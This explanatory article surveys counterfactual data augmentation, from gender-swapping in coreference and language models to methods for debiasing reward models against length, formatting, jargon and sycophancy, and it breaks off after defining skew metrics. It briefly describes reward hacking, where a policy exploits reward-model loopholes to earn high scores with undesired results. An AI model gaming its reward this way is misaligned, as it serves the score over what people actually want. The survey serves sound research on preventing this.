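# What fairness research on counterfactual augmentation teaches about debiasing reward models

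## What is a biased reward model, and what is a counterfactual pair?

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains a machine-learning model not to rely on a feature that should not matter. The trainer copies examples from the training data, edits one attribute in each copy, gives the edited copies suitable labels, and trains on both originals and copies. Researchers in language processing developed the method in the late 2010s to reduce gender bias, at first by swapping words such as "he" and "she". More recently, others have applied it to reward models, which score the answers of AI systems and often give extra credit for length, formatting, jargon or flattery.

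Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) has a mixed record in fairness work. Some edits left traces of the attribute behind or covered only part of what mattered. Some fixes improved the bias measure but changed little else, and sometimes one bias fell while another rose. People who use CDA on reward models could run into the same problems, and a reward model's flaws also affect the models that learn from its scores.

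### How preference pairs become scores

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its builders usually take a pretrained language model and replace the final output layer with a small one that produces a score (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The training data are preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label from a person or another language model saying which is better. The label is only relative, so both answers may be wrong and the chosen one merely less bad, as Lambert (2025) points out in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

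To get from such labels to scores, most builders use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 means a 50% predicted preference, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs:

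$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. So training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and it does so most strongly for pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

The loss does not fix the level of the scores, because adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the gaps between them unchanged. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that rewards for different prompts therefore need not share a common scale. It is safe to compare the scores of two versions of an answer to the same prompt, but comparing scores across two versions of a prompt takes more care.

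### How scores guide a policy

The reward model exists to improve another model, the policy, which writes the answers that users see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

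where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer from the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, typically the policy before this stage of training. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without it, Liu and colleagues warn, the policy may drift away and exploit weaknesses in the reward model when it should be getting better.

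Best-of-N sampling is simpler because it doesn't change the policy. The policy generates N answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. In one row of Lambert's worked example, four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the user gets the first. If the trainer then fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the reward model's score with $\beta \log [\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, which measures how much more likely the answer is under the policy than under the reference model.

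### Where the bias comes from

A preference pair that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, shows the difficulty. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, who was president when the data were collected. Its 33-word reply also included a note that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The user preferred the second answer.

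The user presumably preferred it because it was right, but it was also much longer, and the label does not record the reason. A reward model could fit this pair by learning to give higher scores to correct names, to long answers, or to any mixture of the two.

Suppose it learns a mixture, with 1 point for the correct name and 0.05 points per word. (The numbers are invented. Real reward models have no such tidy formula.) Four possible answers then get these scores:

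| | Names Ramaphosa (correct) | Names Zuma (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 33 words, with the advice to check | 2.65 | 1.65 |

The reward model ranks the pair from PRISM correctly. It scores the long correct answer 2.55 points above the short wrong one, which gives a 93% predicted probability that people will prefer the correct answer. But when the correct answer is concise and the wrong one is long, the model scores the wrong answer 0.55 points higher and gives a 63% probability that people will prefer it. Best-of-N sampling would then return the wrong answer to the user.

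Correctness here is a relevant feature because it should affect the score. Length is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but should not affect the score. A reward model is biased if its scores depend on spurious features. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) similarly describe spurious correlations as behaviours that earn reward because they usually accompany the true objective, though they have no value in themselves. When a policy exploits such a loophole and gets high scores but undesired results, they and others call this reward hacking.

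The advice to check recent sources was arguably useful, so some of those extra words may have deserved credit. More generally, longer answers often contain more detail, and detail is often worth having. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by defining relevant features causally. It assumes that the true reward depends only on the prompt and on attributes such as factuality and relevance, and that this dependence would stay the same if different people labelled the data or a different model wrote the answers. Correlations with length or formatting might well change in those cases. Under this definition, length is spurious once everything that usually comes with it has been accounted for separately. The paper also allows that the spurious attributes may be numerous and unknown, which makes a complete list hard to write.

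Real training data contain such patterns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models are trained on. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that could detect only formatting would fit this figure by giving formatted answers a bonus of $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, or about 0.64 points. A model that measured quality perfectly might not need this bonus, but real reward models measure it imperfectly, so rewarding an easily detected feature such as formatting can still lower their loss.

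Some reward-model biases start with the people who label the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators systematically reward sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and that length is a dominant style factor in large-scale human voting. It also lists overconfidence, answer position, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details among the documented biases of reward models.

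A strong preference for a feature does not prove bias, because people may share that preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues found an 89.5% preference for the structured version of an answer, but people liked structure too. Reward models disagreed with people about structure in roughly 15% of cases, the lowest rate for any feature, compared with more than 50% for jargon and vagueness. A trainer who drove every such preference down to zero would sometimes move the model away from what people want.

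*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, directly tests whether they prefer a long wrong answer to a concise correct one. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the hard pairings as those in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *RM-Bench* evaluated nearly 40 reward models, and even the best of them struggled to beat chance on these pairings.

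### The counterfactual idea in fairness

Fairness researchers had already faced a version of this problem. A lender's or an insurer's model should not depend on a person's race, but race is correlated with many things that the model legitimately uses. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a test: a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same in a world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, a prediction $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if

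$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the protected attribute $A$. Here $a$ is the person's actual value of $A$, $x$ stands for their other observed characteristics, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction they would have received if $A$ had been $a'$. Both sides concern the same person, with the same actual record. To work out the right-hand side, one infers from that record the background factors that nobody observes, changes $A$, and recomputes everything that $A$ influences.

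Hiding the attribute from the model is not enough, as Kusner and colleagues show with an example about red cars. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who prices on car colour alone therefore overcharges that group without using race. In a linear version of the example, adding race to the model fixes this. If the preference for red is $X = \alpha A + \beta U$, where $A$ is race and $U$ is aggressiveness, then $U = (X - \alpha A)/\beta$, so the insurer needs both $X$ and $A$ to recover aggressiveness, which is what causes accidents.

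Applying that definition takes a causal model of people's lives, which is a lot to ask for. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, made it practical for text by changing words instead of people. Their example was a classifier that estimates whether an internet comment is toxic. It rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. Their definition requires

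$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

for every text $x$ and every counterfactual $x'$ of it, where $f$ is the classifier's output and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. In their main version, which they call counterfactual token fairness, the counterfactuals come from swapping one identity word for another from a fixed list. The gap in the example is 0.96, so the classifier fails for any sensible tolerance. This is a narrower test than the one for people, since it catches only what the listed words reveal, and Garg and colleagues exempt swaps that change what the correct answer should be. It also avoids the awkward question of what it would even mean to change someone's race and leave the rest of their life in place.

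The step that brings reward models within reach came from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They replaced the protected attribute with any information $Z$ that should not influence the prediction. A sentiment classifier, for instance, should give the same output for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". If $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with all else fixed, then a predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ when

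$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$ (strictly, with exceptions of probability zero). When $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex or race, this is the same thing as counterfactual fairness. When $Z$ is the padding in an answer, it is a condition on reward models, and the imaginary model in the table violates it by 1.55 points. The mathematics does not decide what belongs in $Z$. Veitch and colleagues treat that as a judgement for each analyst to make about each application, and so the dispute over whether the extra 31 words deserved credit has to be settled before anyone tests for invariance.

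### Two kinds of edit

Someone has to write the counterfactual text $X(z')$. A counterfactual pair is a text and an edited copy meant to differ from it in only one chosen attribute. There are two kinds of counterfactual pair, and they are easy to confuse.

A label-preserving edit changes something that should not affect the label, so the correct label stays the same. For example, "Some people are gay" becomes "Some people are straight", and both are non-toxic. A label-changing edit alters a relevant feature, so the correct label changes too. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews to reverse their verdict, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and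 raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. The data then contained a negative and a positive review that mention the sports genre in the same words.

In the table of scores, a label-preserving edit moves an answer up or down a column. Padding "Cyril Ramaphosa" to 33 words without adding anything useful should not change its score, so the original and the copy form a tie. A label-changing edit moves an answer along a row. If Zuma's name replaces Ramaphosa's and the length stays the same, the copy should lose to the original. Srivastava and colleagues train on both kinds of label. The target preference probability is 1 for the better answer when a relevant attribute has changed, and 0.5 for a tie. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

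To write a label-preserving edit, someone must first identify the spurious feature, so nobody writes edits for a bias they haven't thought of. Label-changing edits require a list of relevant features instead, and they can weaken spurious correlations that nobody has identified, as the sports film example suggests. But this works only if the editor leaves the spurious features unchanged. In the terms of *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), the ideal edit moves an example across the decision boundary by changing only its relevant features.

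Real edits can change more than the intended feature. An answer rewritten for clarity may also become shorter, and a language model asked to add jargon may also smooth the grammar. Bharadwaj and colleagues correct for this with RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). A language model first rewrites an answer to add the feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. RATE compares these two rewrites and leaves out the original, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both texts.

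## How did counterfactual augmentation reduce gender bias in language processing?

Gender swapping started with coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The doctor ran because he is late", a system should link "he" to "the doctor", and it should link "she" just as readily. In 2018, several groups independently found that current systems did not, and two of them responded by training on extra copies of the data with the genders reversed. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, named the method and gave it a general definition.

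### The swapping algorithm

The method takes a dataset $D$ of examples $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a text and $y$ its correct label, and an intervention $c$, which is a rule for editing texts. It returns

$$D \cup \{(c(x),\, y)\}_{(x,y) \in D}$$

The edits are label-preserving, so a lot depends on the rule changing gender and as little else as possible.

For the invented sentence "The doctor phoned her brother because he was late," the label groups expressions that refer to the same person, "the doctor" with "her" and "her brother" with "he". The program looks up each word in a hand-picked dictionary of 124 gendered pairs, such as he–she, actor–actress and king–queen, and finds "her", "brother" and "he".

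The program doesn't swap words in a group that contains a proper noun, because otherwise Queen Elizabeth would become King Elizabeth. Our sentence has no names, so all three words change. "Brother" becomes "sister" and "he" becomes "she". "Her" could become either "him" or "his", but the part-of-speech tags mark it as a possessive here, so the program changes it to "his". The copy reads "The doctor phoned his sister because she was late", and the groups are the same as before.

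If the sentence had started with "Queen Elizabeth", the program would have left "Queen" and "her" alone and changed only "brother" to "sister" and "he" to "she". The result, "Queen Elizabeth phoned her sister because she was late", still has the right label, but the pronoun's gender no longer helps identify who was late.

The copies help by balancing how often each pronoun appears with an occupation. Suppose 90 of 100 sentences about doctors use "he" and 10 use "she". Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped adds 10 sentences with "he" and 90 with "she", which makes 100 of each. The pronoun then carries no information about the occupation, so associating the two doesn't improve a model's predictions.

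### The first results

To measure bias, Lu and colleagues wrote 20 templates such as "The [occupation] ran because he was late" and filled them with dozens of occupations. For each sentence they compared the system's score for linking the occupation to "he" with its score for linking it to "she". Their summary measure is

$$\text{occupation bias} = \frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{o \in O} \Big|\, \text{mean}_t \big[\, s_{t,o}(\text{he}) - s_{t,o}(\text{she}) \,\big] \Big|$$

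where $O$ is the set of occupations, $t$ runs over the templates and $s$ is the system's score. A system that ignores gender gets 0.

They applied CDA to a neural coreference system that Lee and colleagues had published in 2017, which was then the state of the art. They compared CDA with an older method that works on word embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent words. That method finds the direction in which "he" differs from "she" and removes that component from words that should be neutral, such as "programmer".

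| Training | Occupation bias | F1 (accuracy on the standard test) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 3.00 | 67.20 |
| Debiased embeddings | 2.03 | 67.10 |
| CDA | 1.03 | 67.40 |
| CDA and debiased embeddings | 0.51 | 67.10 |

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) removed about two thirds of the measured bias without reducing accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points, which is too small a gain to mean much. Adding the debiased embeddings halved the remaining bias.

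Combining CDA with embedding debiasing could also overcorrect. A second coreference system, by Clark and Manning, kept adjusting its embeddings during training. CDA alone reduced its bias from 2.95 to 0.93. When Lu and colleagues also debiased the embeddings both before and after training, the bias measure was 2.89. The average with signs kept was −2.89, so practically every occupation now leaned towards "she". F1 also fell by more than 3 points.

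Lu and colleagues also tracked bias during training. In both the coreference system and a small language model, bias grew as the loss fell on the original data, but it grew much less with CDA. The association between gender and occupation helps predict the original text, so a model that fits that text better tends to use the association more. Training pushes reward models to give credit for formatting for the same reason.

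In the language model, a cruder version of the swap, without the exception for names, cut bias by 85%, compared with 46% for the careful version. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same crude swap produced the test sentences. But the careful version left every sentence about a named person untreated, a problem that later researchers tried to fix.

### A harder test

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), the other group that proposed swapping, built a more demanding test called WinoBias in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. It has 3,160 sentences that mention two people by occupation and then use a pronoun. A sentence of this kind would be "The lawyer called the hairdresser because she needed a haircut." The meaning of the sentence, not gender, shows that "she" is the lawyer. But women were 35% of lawyers and 92% of hairdressers in the US labour statistics they used, so a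 system that relies on stereotypes may pick the hairdresser. To pass, a system must be equally accurate on sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it.

Most coreference systems of the time were trained on OntoNotes, a dataset that made failure likely. Over 80% of the entities its gendered pronouns referred to were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title.

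Zhao and colleagues replaced names with placeholders so that no name would conflict with a swapped pronoun. For example, their program turned "John went to his house" into "E1 went to her house". They got the swapping rules from crowd workers, who rewrote gendered phrases from OntoNotes for the opposite gender.

Lee and colleagues' system originally scored 74.9 on stereotypical sentences of the haircut type and 47.7 on the others, a gap of 27.2 points. After treatment the scores were 62.4 and 60.3, a gap of 2.1, and the average stayed at 61.3. The system lost about 12 points on the stereotypical sentences because it stopped using the stereotype. On an easier set of sentences, which grammar alone can resolve, the gap fell from 11.3 to 0.4, but the average also dropped, from 82.9 to 78.2. F1 on OntoNotes fell from 67.2 to 66.5.

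That treatment included debiased embeddings and anonymous names as well as swapping. Results on a separate development set suggest that swapping accounted for most of the reduction in bias. Removing names reduced the larger gap from 26.6 to 21.3 points, and adding the swapped copies reduced it further to 5.9.

### Names and grammatical gender

Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, point out a drawback of anonymising. The texts a system processes in use contain names, and names reveal gender. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, had already objected to the alternative of leaving sentences about named people as they are. Their example is a text about a man called Tom, in which "he" is a powerful executive. The exception for proper nouns leaves "he" unchanged, so the copy is identical to the original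 and the association between "he" and "powerful executive" occurs twice.

Suppose 30 of the 90 sentences with "he" in the earlier count give the doctor's name. The copies then contain 60 sentences with "she", 10 with "he", and the 30 protected ones unchanged. The enlarged set has 130 sentences with "he" and 70 with "she", so it is still 65% male.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues swapped first names as well as gendered words. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and used an algorithm to pair names that were similar in frequency and in how strongly they indicate gender. If the algorithm considered only frequency, it might pair John with Taylor, a name that both men and women have, and the swap would often fail to change the gender. Pairing names only by how strongly they indicate gender might match the common James with the rare Sybil, which would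 then appear mostly in text originally written about men and become a new marker of them.

They also avoided duplicating the corpus, because duplication gives it unusual statistics, with almost every word occurring an even number of times and hardly any occurring just once. Instead, they chose at random, with equal probability, whether to keep each document or replace it with its swapped version, a method they called counterfactual data substitution.

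They tested both changes on word embeddings. One test measures whether mathematical words sit closer to male words and artistic words closer to female ones, with 0 meaning no difference. On a corpus of news text, the untreated embeddings scored 1.32. The grammar-aware swap of Lu and colleagues lowered this only to 1.16, while names and substitution together lowered it to −0.19. The reductions were smaller on Wikipedia, where the corresponding scores were 1.64, 1.52 and 1.05.

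Hall Maudslay and colleagues also tested whether the words that had been most biased still clustered by gender after treatment. They clustered less, with purity falling by 49% on average across the two corpora. The success was partial, because a classifier could still recover the old gender association of 88.9% of these words on Wikipedia.

The word pairs cause some problems. The dictionary of Lu and colleagues matches "manager" with "manageress", which, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues note, teaches the model that a manager is a man. Words like "breastfeed" have no counterpart, and a list of pairs leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

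In languages with grammatical gender, a better list of words to swap would not have been enough. Making the Spanish sentence "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) feminine changes four of its six words, giving "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta." *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that makes such changes in four steps. It analyses the sentence's grammar, switches the gender of one noun that denotes a person, works out which other words must change to agree with it, and writes those words in their new forms.

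Working out which words must follow is the hard part. The program looks for the most probable sequence of grammatical tags $m$, where

$$\Pr(m \mid T, p) \propto \prod_{(i,j,\ell) \in T} \phi_i(m_i)\; \psi(m_i, m_j \mid p_i, p_j, \ell)$$

Here $T$ is the sentence's parse tree, $p$ lists the parts of speech, and each triple $(i, j, \ell)$ is a grammatical link of type $\ell$ between two words. The factor $\psi$ is large when the tags of linked words, such as an adjective and its noun, agree as the language requires. The program learns $\psi$ from annotated sentences. The factor $\phi$ is larger when a word keeps its existing tag, which discourages unnecessary changes.

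The method produced the right form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the noun it started from. Most errors were words it failed to change. For example, in "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it may make "ingeniero" feminine but leave "escritor" masculine.

Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on the enlarged corpora. On the original Spanish text, the model gave "El ingeniero bueno" (the good male engineer) a log-probability 3.7 higher than the feminine equivalent. Their method reduced the gap to 2.0. A word-for-word swap did not reduce it, and made the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" more probable than the correct masculine phrase. Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, the new method cut stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, with a factor of 5.0 in Spanish and 1.2 in Italian.

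### Treating a model before others adapt it

By 2020, many language systems started from a pretrained model such as BERT, which Google had trained on large amounts of general text and others then fine-tuned for their own tasks. If CDA worked during pretraining, nobody would have to repeat it for each task. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, tried this with BERT and a related model, ALBERT, using gender-swapped sentences from Wikipedia.

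They fine-tuned the models on three tasks and measured how much gender affected the results. The coreference measure uses test sentences from Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in a paper also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. It correlates a model's tendency to link "she" to an occupation with the share of women in that occupation. The similarity measure does the same for how much closer in meaning a model rates "A nurse is walking" to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking". In the third task, the models predicted people's professions from real online biographies, and the measure is how steeply the accuracy gap between women and men changes with the share of women in the profession.

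| Measure (0 is best) | BERT | BERT with CDA | ALBERT | ALBERT with CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Accuracy on all three tasks stayed within a point of the untreated models' accuracy. CDA greatly reduced bias on the two measures that use template sentences, but not on the biographies. Webster and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the biography result because the data contain labelling errors, though it is the only one of the three measures that uses ordinary text.

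They also noticed that CDA helped most when the test used the same kind of gendered words they had swapped in training. In another test, they counted the completions that BERT produced significantly more often for one gender. With phrases such as "the poetess", the count fell from 1.0 to 0.1 per template, but with first names, which they had not swapped, it fell only from 3.4 to 3.1.

So in a further experiment they swapped only names beginning with A to M and then tested names from N to Z. When the replacement name had a randomly chosen gender, the count for A to M fell from 3.9 to 1.2, and the count for N to Z fell from 2.5 to 2.0. Some of the benefit spread to names they hadn't swapped, but most of it did not.

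Training on the swapped sentences alone changed the measures of gender correlation more than training on the originals and copies together, but it sometimes reversed the correlation, another case of overcorrection. Fine-tuning on sentence similarity brought back some of the gender correlation, though less in the treated model than in the untreated one.

The repeated runs in this study varied the later training on each task, so they don't show how much the results depend on chance in pretraining. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) made it possible to test this by pretraining BERT many times and applying CDA to each copy.

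### Editing until the label changes

All of this work uses edits that leave the label unchanged. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues began a separate line of research with film reviews rewritten so that their labels change. This research aimed to stop classifiers from relying on spurious features of any kind, not only gender.

Two crowd workers revised each of 2,500 film reviews to reverse its verdict, and the researchers kept one revision for nearly every review, which gave 1,707 pairs for training. Each revision took about five minutes and paid 65 cents. The study cost $10,778, including a second dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. Workers found many ways to reverse a verdict, and when two people revised the same review, the places they edited overlapped by only about a quarter.

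The researchers first trained a small neural network, of a type common before BERT, on the original reviews. It classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of revised ones, where guessing would give 50%. Trained on originals and revisions together, it reached 81.5% on original reviews and 92.0% on revised ones. Training on the same total number of unedited reviews gave 80.4% and 59.6%, so the extra data alone does not explain the improvement.

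BERT was more robust to begin with, scoring 87.4% on the original test and 82.2% on the edited one. Training on the combined data raised these scores to 88.5% and 95.1%. For BERT, though, training on an equal number of unedited reviews gave a slightly better score on the original test, 90.2%.

Some of the improvement on revised reviews may reflect the workers' writing habits, since BERT could tell a revised review from an original 77.3% of the time. Results on other kinds of text are better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of model on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Models trained on the combined data beat those trained on the same number of unedited reviews in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews, for instance, rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

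The words that a simple word-counting classifier relied on suggest why. Trained on unedited reviews, it treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. The editors left such words unchanged, as in the sports film example, so the words lost their influence when the classifier was trained on the original and edited reviews together.

### Counterfactuals written by models

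Human editors are slow, and swapping words with a dictionary ignores context. Tokpo and Calders found that the dictionary of Hall Maudslay and colleagues turned a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". It also lacked "herself", so a woman teaching herself to program became a man called Anthony who was "teaching herself".

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian and colleagues (2022) collected 98,000 demographic edits written by people and trained a model to make similar edits. They used it to rewrite training text on a large scale, then pretrained a language model, FairBERTa, on the result. On their measures, FairBERTa was fairer than the same kind of model pretrained on the original text, and it did no worse at other tasks.

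Tokpo and Calders repaired the dictionary's output automatically instead of relying on human edits. One model finds words that look out of place, such as "Spinster" before "of Accountancy", another replaces them with something plausible, and a classifier discards any text whose gender has not changed. A generator is then trained on the cleaned pairs, and a second network, the discriminator, penalises it whenever the gender of the output stays the same.

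The names dictionary and the generator reduced bias by similar amounts. Tokpo and Calders first exaggerated the gender imbalance in their datasets to make differences visible. On biographies, the difference between men and women in the rate of correct positive predictions was 0.105 without either method, 0.045 with the dictionary and 0.043 with the generator. On a set of toxic comments, the dictionary cut the difference from 0.940 to 0.021, and the generator cut it to 0.039.

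The cleaning was essential, because a generator trained on raw dictionary output left the figure for the biographies at 0.097. Even the generator trained on cleaned output could change more than gender. In one biography, it also changed a Bachelor of Nursing to a Master.

Parihar, Parde and colleagues introduced the most recent method, Context-CDA, in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (February 2026). Dictionary CDA tends to make language models worse at language, which they attribute to the swapped sentences being too simple and too unlike natural text. To fix this, Context-CDA starts with an ordinary dictionary swap and then uses a larger model, Llama 3 8B, to rephrase the sentence with more context.

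A filter then samples several rephrasings of each sentence, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the probability spreads over different meanings. It drops the 30% of sentences with the widest spread, on the theory that they would hamper the smaller model's training.

Parihar and colleagues tested five models, all small by 2026 standards. The table gives results for two of them on StereoSet, a standard benchmark. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a stereotypical completion above an anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage in which it ranks a meaningful completion above a meaningless one.

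| | BERT: stereotype | BERT: language | GPT-2: stereotype | GPT-2: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Dictionary CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Dictionary CDA lowered BERT's language ability by more than 11 points, and Context-CDA lowered it by about 1. Context-CDA reduced bias only slightly more than the dictionary did, moving BERT about a fifth of the way to a neutral score and GPT-2 about half of the way. On a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is again ideal, it improved on the dictionary for BERT (53.43 against 54.96) but not for GPT-2 (50.76 against 50.01). After fine-tuning for practical tasks such as classifying biographies, the two methods left about the same amount of bias on most measures.

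## How is counterfactual augmentation used on reward models?

A dictionary of word pairs can be used to swap gender in a sentence, but not to add or remove padding or flattery, so people who apply CDA to reward models ask a language model to rewrite whole answers or reuse answers from elsewhere in the data. The gender-swapped copy of a sentence about a doctor also keeps the original's label, whereas an edited answer has no label until someone pairs it with another answer and decides which is better.

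Researchers use counterfactual augmentation on reward models in five main ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues add a known bias, such as jargon, to the losing answer of a preference pair. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does the same but searches for the biases first. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) separates length from content. *RRM*, short for "robust reward model" (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), uses answers from other prompts. With their Crome method, Srivastava and colleagues edit relevant features such as accuracy.

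To compare them, take a prompt that Bharadwaj and colleagues use as an illustration: "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" Suppose people chose the first of these two invented answers over the second:

- Chosen (19 words): "Regular exercise lowers blood pressure and strengthens bones. People who exercise often have lower blood pressure and stronger bones."
- Rejected (7 words): "It lowers blood pressure and reduces stress."

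Each answer names two benefits, but the chosen one names them twice, so it may have been chosen for its length. The table shows what each recipe would do with this pair, using edits that are also invented.

| Recipe | New text | Label | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a known bias | Rejected answer with jargon: "It attenuates hypertension and downregulates cortisol." | Chosen answer wins | Scoring jargon lower |
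| Add a discovered bias | Rejected answer with a confidence level: "It lowers blood pressure and reduces stress, with roughly 90% confidence." | Chosen answer wins | Scoring stated confidence lower |
| Separate length from content | Chosen answer cut to 7 words: "It lowers blood pressure and strengthens bones." | Rejected answer wins, if the cut reverses the reward model's preference | Ignoring length |
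| | Chosen answer made emptier at the same length: "Regular exercise affects blood pressure and bones. People who exercise often have different blood pressure and different bones." | Chosen answer wins | Noticing content |
| Borrow answers | An answer to a cooking prompt: "Simmer the tomatoes for 20 minutes." | Chosen and rejected answers both beat it | Reading the prompt |
| | The cooking answer and one about trains: "The last train leaves at midnight." | Tie | Ignoring style |
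| Edit relevant features | Chosen answer made less accurate: it now says that exercise weakens bones | Chosen answer wins | Noticing accuracy |
| | Rejected answer made more complete: "It lowers blood pressure, reduces stress and helps prevent diabetes." | New answer beats the rejected one | Noticing completeness |
| | Both original answers, under the prompt "How do I reset my router?" | Tie | Ignoring everything else |

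### Adding the bias to the losing answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues made training data for five biases: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each bias, they searched the Skywork collection for pairs in which neither answer showed it, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. This produced between 500 and 1,000 pairs per bias. For structure and jargon, they mixed in 250 ordinary examples to keep the training data from drifting too far from normal. They then fine-tuned four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on this data.

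To measure the effect, they used 100 test pairs for each bias. Each pair contains a base answer and a version with more of the feature, and three people judged which was better. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the biased version the higher score. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the reward model disagrees with the majority of the three people. In symbols,

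$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] \qquad\qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\, \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i \,\big|$$

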